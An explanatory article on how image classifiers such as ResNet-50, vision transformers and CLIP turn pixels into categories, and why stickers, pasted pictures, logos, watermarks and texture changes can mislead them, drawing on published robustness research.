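# Why image-recognition models can be fooled by patches and overlays

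## How does an image classifier turn pixels into a category?

Image classifiers are programs that recognize what a digital picture shows and assign it to a category such as "banana", "toaster" or "scuba diver". Nearly all of them are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using numbers called weights, set by training on example pictures. They are very accurate on ordinary photographs, but a printed sticker, a pasted picture or a handwritten word can change their answer while the object stays in plain view. This happens because of how the arithmetic works, which is easiest to understand by following one photograph, of a banana on a table, from a network's first layer to its last.

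### From pixels to a category

One example is ResNet-50, part of a family of networks introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It is a convolutional network (CNN), which means it applies the same small detectors at every position of the image, layer after layer. The banana photograph enters as a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total.

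The first layer has 64 detectors, or filters. Each covers a window of 7 by 7 pixels and holds one weight for each of the 147 numbers inside it. The network multiplies every number by its weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. In the notation of Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, the result for filter k at position (i, j) is

f(i, j, k) = max(wₖ · x(i, j), 0)

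where x(i, j) is the content of the window and wₖ the filter's weights. This result is an activation, the strength of the response at that position, and the pattern that produces a strong one is a feature. A filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, for instance, responds to an edge between light and dark, such as the banana's outline against the table. The filters move across the picture two pixels at a time and leave behind 64 maps of 112 by 112 activations.

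Later layers do the same to the maps of the layer before, so their features combine earlier ones. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) shows the resulting features in another CNN, InceptionV1, using activations from a million photographs. Early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to eyes, leaves and water, and the last layers to features close to the categories themselves. The atlas of one middle layer has a region for fruit, arranged mostly by colour, where the activations support "lemon", "orange" and "fig". Combining features can also change which category they support. Windows alone support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", but windows, a crane and water together produce "fireboat".

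Deeper activations also depend on more of the photograph. The region of the image that can influence an activation is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) give a rule for its width in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The width starts at one pixel, and each layer with filters k units wide adds k − 1 times the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers. In ResNet-50, the width is 7 pixels after the first layer. The next step keeps only the largest activation in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which increases the width to 11 pixels, and the first 3-by-3 filters after that increase it to 19. By the last layer it is 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the picture. In VGG-16, an older CNN, the final width is 212 pixels.

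Every activation in the last layer of ResNet-50 could depend on the whole scene, but some pixels influence it much more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a pixel at the centre of a receptive field reaches the activation by many paths, and a pixel near the edge by few. They prove that in idealised networks, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of this curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Training widens the area of strong influence somewhat, so the proof describes a tendency rather than a fixed limit. Even so, an activation whose receptive field spans the photograph may depend mostly on one part of it.

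The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 activations at each position. The network then averages each of the 2,048 over all 49 positions, a step called pooling. These averages are the representation, the list of numbers that stands for the picture in all later steps. Lin and colleagues, who proposed this kind of averaging, considered it an advantage that it sums out spatial information. A banana on the left gives much the same list as a banana on the right, but the list no longer directly records where anything was. A single number in the list is also no more meaningful than a mixture of them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the pictures that most strongly excite one unit with those that most strongly excite a random mixture of units, and found that the pictures within each set shared equally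 recognisable features.

One layer remains. For each category it holds 2,048 weights, one per entry of the representation; it multiplies, adds, and produces a raw score called a logit. With a thousand categories there are a thousand logits, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

Suppose a classifier has only three categories, with logits of 8 for "banana", 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "toaster". The softmax would give them probabilities of about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%, and the classifier would report "banana". Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising another category's logit lowers the probability of "banana" even if the logit for "banana" stays the same. Researchers often call the highest probability the model's confidence, but it measures how far one logit is above the others, and the formula doesn't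 base it on how likely the classifier is to be right.

### Where the weights come from

The thousand categories belong to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image classifiers through a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how it was made in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and search engines, then paid workers to confirm by majority vote that each contained the intended object. The competition's training set has about 1.2 million photographs. A check of 1,500 test images found only five labelling errors. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, 118 of the thousand categories are breeds of dog, and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

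Every training photograph has exactly one label, however many objects it contains. If a photograph labelled "banana" also shows a bowl, the answer "bowl" counts as an error.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of photographs, and a formula called the loss scores its answers. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "banana" and the model gives it a probability of 97%, the loss is 0.03; at 1%, it is 4.6. The training algorithm uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch. Kaiming He and colleagues used batches of 256 photographs and up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through ImageNet.

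### Vision transformers and CLIP

A vision transformer (ViT) computes its representation differently. In the design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the model cuts the picture into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, 196 of them for a 224-pixel square, and converts each into a list of numbers with a marker for its position. Each layer then updates every tile's list with a weighted mixture of all the tiles' lists, using weights computed from the picture's content. This operation is called self-attention. An extra list that belongs to no tile passes through the same layers, and its final state is the representation. Each layer of a CNN is built to combine neighbouring positions, but a ViT must learn from data which tiles belong together. Trained on ImageNet alone, ViTs scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets. After training on some 300 million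 images, the largest reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the best CNNs of the time. Distance also matters less in a ViT, so one corner of the picture can affect another within the first few layers. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that some parts of even the lowest layers mix nearby tiles, while others mix tiles that are far apart.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learns from images paired with text instead of images labelled by category. Its training set was 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One network, which can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, turns an image into a list of numbers. A second network turns a text into a list of the same length, and the cosine of the angle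 between the two lists measures how well they match. Training takes 32,768 image-text pairs at a time, raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of the wrong pairings, of which each batch has more than a billion. To name an object, the user supplies candidate captions such as "A photo of a banana." and "A photo of a toaster." A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and the model chooses the most probable caption. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet with this method, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs. It also learned to read text inside pictures, which helps it match images to captions.

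### What the training objective leaves open

Training teaches a model to use whatever features of an image help predict its label or caption. For "banana", these include yellow, a curved outline and brown speckles. They might also include a fruit bowl, if enough of the training photographs of bananas show one. The loss has no term that separates the features that make something a banana from those that often appear alongside one.

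In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example to show that a network can learn a different rule from the one intended. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched category, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network had no way to determine from the data which rule the experimenters intended. A CNN would have avoided this shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a network's design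 narrows the range of rules it might learn but doesn't fully determine which one it learns.

The same problem occurs in subtler forms with real photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, both in the training set and on farms, so grass is real evidence for a cow. But Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognize a cow at the beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Testing a classifier on more photographs of the same kind cannot expose its reliance on grass, because that reliance gives the right answer on them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a larger collection doesn't remove the problem either, because it contains the same associations.

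### Adversarial examples

Shortcuts cause accidental failures, but researchers can also search for failures deliberately. Szegedy and colleagues did this in the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took a correctly classified photograph x and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign x + r to a category they had chosen. For the CNN AlexNet, the altered photographs in their published examples look the same as the originals, yet the network labelled every one of them "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise is far less harmful. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% correctly when noise made them almost unreadable to people, but it classified none correctly after computed changes about a sixteenth as large.

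Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how tiny changes to many pixel values can change a classifier's answer. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, it rises when every value with a positive weight is increased by a tiny amount ε and every value with a negative weight is reduced by ε. With n values and weights of average size m, the total rise is ε × m × n. For an image of 150,528 numbers and an ε of 0.007, that is more than a thousand times the average weight. Deep networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums for the same method to work. Changing each value once in this way, by no more than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed the category that the CNN GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because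 they work well on naturally occurring pictures but are exposed as a façade on other inputs.

In the wider sense, an adversarial example is any input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong, whether or not people can see the change. Some papers, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), still use the term only for changes that people cannot see.

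Attacks differ in what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects each logit, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no access to the model's internals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. On ImageNet that error can be minor, and *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. A targeted attack must produce one chosen category, and Kurakin and colleagues made theirs harder by choosing the category to which the model gave the lowest probability.

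Black-box attacks are possible largely because an adversarial example built against one model often fools another, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks of different design, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Across their pairs of digit classifiers, one classifier's error rate on examples made for the other ranged from 2% to 87%.

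A sticker can change a classifier's answer while leaving most pixels unaltered, unlike tiny changes, which must cover nearly every pixel to have a large combined effect. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) reports that placing a printed sticker on a table beside a banana changed a CNN's answer from "banana" at 97% to "toaster" at 99%. The banana was uncovered, and the model classifies ordinary photographs of bananas correctly.

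## What makes two pictures look alike to a model?

A classifier reports "banana" for a new photograph when the photograph's representation is similar enough to those of the bananas in its training set. This similarity is a number. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, measure it with the dot product of the two representations:

k(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)

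Here x and x′ are two pictures, and Φ stands for everything the network does up to the pooling step, so Φ(x) is the representation of x. The dot product multiplies each entry of Φ(x) by the matching entry of Φ(x′) and adds up the results.

A very simple representation might have only two entries, one for yellow and one for curved outlines. Suppose one banana has the vector (3, 2), another banana (2, 3) and a white toaster (0, 1). The dot product measures how similar two vectors are. It is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 for the two bananas, but only 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 for the first banana and the toaster. A yellow sticker that raises the toaster's first entry to 3 also raises its similarity to the first banana from 2 to 11, although the toaster's shape stays the same. CLIP uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so compares only their directions.

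Any classifier built on a representation depends on these similarities. For a common type of linear classifier, the support vector machine, Kauffmann and colleagues write the score of a picture x as

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ) + θ

where x₁ to xₙ are the training pictures and θ is a constant. The weights α are positive for examples of the category, negative for counterexamples, and zero for pictures that play no part. A new picture scores highly if it resembles the examples more than the counterexamples, whatever the resemblance consists of.

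In most image models, groups of similar pictures form as a by-product of training. ResNet-50 has a single list of weights for "banana", and training pushes the representation of every photograph with that label towards a large dot product with that list. These representations therefore move in a common direction, whichever features produce the change. CLIP has no fixed categories, but its training brings photographs with similar captions together in much the same way. Most image models never run a clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups by similarity. When researchers describe clusters in a representation, they have usually found them afterwards with a separate program.

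### Statistics that ignore position

Pictures with quite different layouts can have similar representations, because pooling averages each feature over all positions. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied a somewhat richer summary that also ignores position. They wanted a mathematical description of textures, which are patterns such as fur or gravel whose statistics stay roughly the same across a region. Their description uses the activations of VGG-19, a CNN trained to recognize objects, and consists of a table for each layer called the Gram matrix:

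Gᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

Fᵢ(p) is the activation of feature i at position p, and N is the number of positions. (Gatys and colleagues leave out the division by N, which only changes the scale.) An entry is large when two features are often strong in the same place.

Take two features and four positions, with F₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and F₂ = (1, 0, 0, 1). Each feature is active at two of the four positions, and they coincide only at the first:

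G₁₁ = (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

G₂₂ = (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5

G₁₂ = (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25

Reversing the order of the positions for both features, as if someone had cut the picture into four tiles and laid them out backwards, gives F₁ = (0, 1, 0, 1) and F₂ = (1, 0, 0, 1). The features now coincide at the last position instead of the first, but all three values are the same as before. But if F₁ keeps its original values and only F₂ moves, to (1, 0, 1, 0), the two always coincide and G₁₂ rises to 0.5. The Gram matrix records which features occur together, but not where. Simple averages record even less, since each feature's average is 0.5 in all three cases.

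These statistics hold enough information to recreate many textures. Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices in several layers matched those of a chosen picture. For natural textures, the results were almost indistinguishable from the originals, though the method sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls. When they used an ordinary photograph from ImageNet, the new picture kept small pieces of the scene but lost their overall arrangement. The method also failed when the network had random weights, so it depends on features the network learned in training.

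Gatys and colleagues then tested whether the same statistics could identify objects. They trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of the ImageNet training photographs. Using the matrix from the network's last pooling layer, the classifier had the correct label among its five most probable answers for 87.7% of test photographs. The full VGG-19 reached 88.6% on this measure, which is called top-5 accuracy. Discarding the positions in that layer therefore lowered top-5 accuracy by less than one percentage point.

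People and image-recognition models group textures differently. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 photographs that people had assigned to 47 texture categories, such as "striped" and "blotchy". They used a clustering algorithm to divide the photographs into 47 groups by the distances between their Gram matrices. If these groups had matched the human categories perfectly, knowing a photograph's group would have provided about 5.5 bits of information about its category. The best result from 12 CNNs was about 2.7 bits, or half. Another clustering method might recover more, but people evidently wouldn't always use the same word for pictures with similar Gram matrices.

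### Classifying from small fragments

The 87.7% result doesn't prove that the arrangement of parts is unnecessary for recognizing objects. An activation in the last layers of VGG-19 can depend on most of the picture, so a single feature may already respond to several parts in a particular arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, ruled this out by limiting the receptive field. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. In the resulting networks, called BagNets, each activation in the last convolutional layer depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

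A BagNet calculates the evidence for every category separately in each square and then averages it:

z_c = (1/N) Σₚ e_c(p)

where e_c(p) is the evidence for category c from the square at position p, and z_c is the logit. Shuffling the squares would leave the answer unchanged. With squares of 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture's area, the network reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet. With squares of 17 pixels it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

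Because the logit is a simple average, Brendel and Bethge could identify exactly which squares produced an answer. Many showed part of the object, such as a flamingo's beak. But the strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, often came from human fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold up the fish. Text was evidence for "book jacket", which led to confusion with T-shirts and websites. VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, made some of the same errors. Both networks misclassified a photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", and the squares with the most evidence for the apple showed the edges of a sliced green cucumber.

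Brendel and Bethge tested how far ordinary networks work like a BagNet. They covered parts of a picture one at a time, added up the changes in the score, and compared the total with the change from covering all the parts at once. In a BagNet the two agree as long as the parts are far enough apart, because each part contributes to the score independently. Five loose wheels would even give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle would. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but in deeper and more accurate networks the effect of one part depended more on the others.

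A second test gave a similar result. The researchers covered the 100 small squares that a BagNet had rated most important, about 13% of the picture. The average probability of the leading category fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in the deeper ResNet-152. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet using only small fragments, and ordinary CNNs rely on many of the same fragments as BagNets, but the deeper networks also use relationships between distant parts. Neither test shows whether a network prefers texture to shape. Researchers study that preference with pictures that combine the texture of one object with the shape of another.

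### Features that unlike things share

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* maps the features of InceptionV1 and shows that one feature can contribute to several categories that have little in common. Shan Carter and colleagues recorded the activations at one random position in each of a million photographs. In a typical layer, each photograph gave a list of perhaps 512 numbers. They used a program called UMAP to lay the lists out on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell, and generated an image that would produce that average. They also estimated which category each cell supported most.

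Some of the sharing between categories is unsurprising. In one middle layer, lakes and oceans occupy the same region of the map. Activations there support "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" as well as "starfish" and "stingray", although the generated images show only water. Carter and colleagues found stranger cases in the last layers, where they compared pairs of similar categories to see which activations favoured one over the other. One activation that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" corresponded to something round, shiny and metallic. It supported "steam locomotive" most strongly, and the network was apparently using the same feature to recognize a diver's air tank.

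Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark" and found a feature that responds to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. To test it, they pasted a picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The small ball presumably added enough of the shared feature to favour the shark over the whale, but too little of a ball's other features to make "baseball" the most probable answer.

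Carter and colleagues also pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan to change the model's answer to "wok", but the noodles lowered the probability of "frying pan" less than the other additions had lowered the probabilities of the original answers. They suspected that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles, which would make noodles real but weak evidence for a wok.

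They then tested ten such pictures on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs from each relevant category. The pasted pictures changed the model's answer to the intended category in about 40% of photographs. When the researchers chose the most effective corner and size for each photograph, the rate rose to about 50%. A pasted picture could also work by covering part of the original object, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise.

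Carter and colleagues tested only one network and chose the ten pictures by hand. They point out that many comparisons between categories reveal no usable picture, and that patches computed by an algorithm work far more reliably. Their examples also involve closely related categories, which are probably easier to confuse than a whale and a toaster. The map is limited to activations from the sampled photographs, and its layout depends on the settings of the program that flattened it. The pasted pictures are stronger evidence than the map because pasting them tested the map's predictions against the network's actual answers.

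### Tags, watermarks and logos

The baseball fooled the model because its stitching resembles a shark's mouth. Other additions work because they often appeared alongside a category in the training pictures without being part of it. Such additions are called spurious cues. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a tag at the bottom naming their source, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

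Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score for a picture among the picture's pixels. They applied it to a neural network and to a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image regions. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier. But in the tagged photographs, the network's score came mainly from the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's came mainly from the tag.

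The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection with several related categories, such as zebras.

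The network relied on a different spurious cue for aeroplanes. The researchers had made each photograph square by repeating its border pixels, which usually added plain blue strips to pictures of aeroplanes. The network treated these strips as evidence for "aeroplane", and filling the borders differently strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this only after using a clustering algorithm to group the network's LRP results. They call such behaviour the Clever Hans effect. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD.

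ImageNet contains spurious cues of the same kind. Researchers already knew that Chinese watermarks influence the category "carton", and *Mark My Words* (2023) showed that they affect many other categories too. Every network in the study was sensitive to them. Leaving out the parts of the representation that responded most to watermarks reduced this sensitivity in networks adapted to new tasks, with no significant loss of accuracy.

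In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) automated the search for misleading logos. They collected about 87,000 logo images from a large set of captioned web pictures. Their program pastes each logo into the top left corner of a set of photographs and measures how often a model such as CLIP then assigns them to a chosen category. One of the researchers removed any logos that actually showed the category. For "traffic light", several of the remaining logos had colours similar to those of a traffic signal, and one caused the model to classify a parking meter as a traffic light.

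Qraitem and colleagues think the colours are the likely reason, which would make this case more like the baseball than the horse tag. Their search doesn't show whether such logos ever appeared near traffic lights in CLIP's training data. The search works as a black-box attack, because the program only needs the model's answers. As a partial defence, they averaged the model's scores over ten crops of each picture, some of which leave out the logo.

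### How the training method affects the choice of cue

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied classifiers trained on images labelled by category. Many newer systems start from a model trained without such labels, an approach called unsupervised learning, and add a small classifier for each task. If the original model represents images as similar because they share a spurious cue, every system built on it may have the same weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues investigated this using X-rays and pictures of trucks and fish in a 2024 preprint, which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

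BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), helps explain why a model represents two pictures as similar. The similarity score is the dot product of the two pictures' representations, which is a sum with one term for each entry. BiLRP traces each term back to the pixels of both pictures and adds up the results, which shows which regions of one picture match which regions of the other.

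The X-ray experiment used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some of the X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had collected them before the pandemic, so all were negative. The rest came from a public collection on GitHub that combined positive and negative X-rays from many sources.

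The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It was right about every NIH X-ray in the test but wrongly reported COVID-19 in ten of the 25 negative X-rays from GitHub, or 40%. With so few X-rays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP rated pairs of X-rays as similar largely because of printed annotations, such as letters near the edge, rather than the lungs. When Kauffmann and colleagues plotted the representations, the X-rays grouped more by source than by diagnosis. The NIH images had fairly uniform annotations, which the classifier used as evidence against COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub had different annotations, so the classifier often classified them as positive. BIFOLD reports that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from the original CLIP.

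Kauffmann and colleagues tested this reliance directly by training linear classifiers to distinguish eight ImageNet categories of truck, using representations from several models. Some ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks have a printed logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test photographs, the accuracy of the CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. More than half of its errors on these pictures were "garbage truck" labels, compared with less than 15% for the other models. They then removed the five sets of activations in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy was now 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it, which is good evidence that the text features had caused the drop.

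The researchers repeated the test with three other models, all ResNet-50s. One was trained on ImageNet's labels, and the other two, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were trained without labels or captions. These two learn to produce similar representations for two differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. The experiment also included a 16-category fish task, for which the researchers compared the full test set with a balanced selection of photographs containing people.

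| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo had almost no effect on the other three models, although their truck classifiers had learned from the same labelled photographs, including the garbage trucks with logos. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method, as well as the data, determines which cue a model uses. Text inside a picture helps CLIP find the right caption, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained without captions, so a small logo in one corner helps them little.

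The truck comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because CLIP also learned from a different and much larger collection of pictures. But a newer result suggests the same thing. In some of its tests, *SwordBench* (2026) overlaid words such as "church" on photographs from ten ImageNet categories, focusing on combinations of word and category that sharply reduce accuracy. The words had no effect on the accuracy of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions.

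Training without captions leads models to rely on other spurious cues. In the fish task, SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost more accuracy than CLIP on photographs with people. BiLRP showed that both responded to the bodies of the people holding the fish, while CLIP responded mainly to faces. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the cropping step. A person in the middle of a photograph usually appears in both cropped versions, so the model can match the versions using features of the person alone, and training does little to develop features for the fish. In over 70% of their errors on these photographs, SimCLR and Barlow Twins assigned the fish to one of the six categories that most often include people, compared with 55% for the model trained with labels.

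## Do models recognise texture instead of shape?

BagNets can classify most ImageNet photographs from small fragments, but ordinary networks may still use the shape of the whole object. Researchers have tested this with pictures in which shape and texture point to different categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) gave a ResNet-50 a photograph of a cat and a version of it with the skin of an elephant. The network classified the original as a tabby cat, at 71%. People still see a cat in the altered version, but the network's most probable answer was "Indian elephant", at 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

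The study made texture bias a standard explanation of how CNNs differ from people. Later experiments support only part of it.

### The cue-conflict test

To make these mixed pictures, called cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also chose 48 texture pictures, three per category. The animal textures usually showed skin or fur, and the bottle textures showed many bottles side by side. All four CNNs in the study classified every one of these pictures correctly.

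The researchers combined the pictures by style transfer. Like texture synthesis, this method matches Gram matrices, but it also keeps the deeper activations close to those of the object photograph. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 in all. Their analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. With its other experiments, the study included 97 people and 48,560 trials. The main result is a ratio called the shape bias:

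shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and N_texture is the number that match the texture's. Answers that match neither are left out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore shape and report the texture.

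Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks preferred texture because it works well for classifying ImageNet photographs. To test this, they made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur keeps its outline, but its fur no longer helps to identify it. A BagNet limited to squares 9 pixels wide reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on it. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% after the same training, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. It also reached 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The network's design had not changed, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the training data had caused the texture bias.

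### Objections to the test images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test images favour texture. Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the white background, so the elephant skin in the first example extends far beyond the cat. A CNN pools its activations over all positions. If the cat occupied 20 of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's last layer, elephant skin could supply evidence at all 49, but the cat's shape mainly at those 20. A network with no preference for texture might then classify the picture as an elephant because elephant skin covers more of it than the cat does.

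There is good evidence for this objection. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut the textures to the object's outline and left the background white, and the CNNs preferred texture less strongly. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues removed the background texture from the cue-conflict images and tested 86 models. Shape-bias scores rose consistently. For ordinary networks, removing the background texture raised the score about as much as training on stylized images did.

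Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture pictures contain colour as well as texture, and that many contain recognisable parts of objects. A "clock" texture made of many clocks still shows dials and hands, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised a small clock.

Their remaining objection is that the icons on the response screen showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged people to choose the shape when they were unsure. This could have raised the human score, but it doesn't affect the networks' scores.

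### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when a photograph lacks one of its usual cues, rather than putting cues in conflict. They took 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To disrupt global shape, the arrangement of the whole object, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the form of parts such as a head or a wheel. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

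Twenty people and twelve models classified the photographs. The people chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Reduced texture | Disrupted global shape | Disrupted local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
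| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 76.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| ViT | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the small tiles were shuffled. The network therefore seems to depend on parts that fit into the coarser grid's tiles, which are about 75 pixels wide, but not into the small ones, which are about 37. A BagNet can learn to classify images from 33-pixel squares, but an ordinary ResNet-50 evidently uses larger pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that this was misread as a texture bias in the cue-conflict test.

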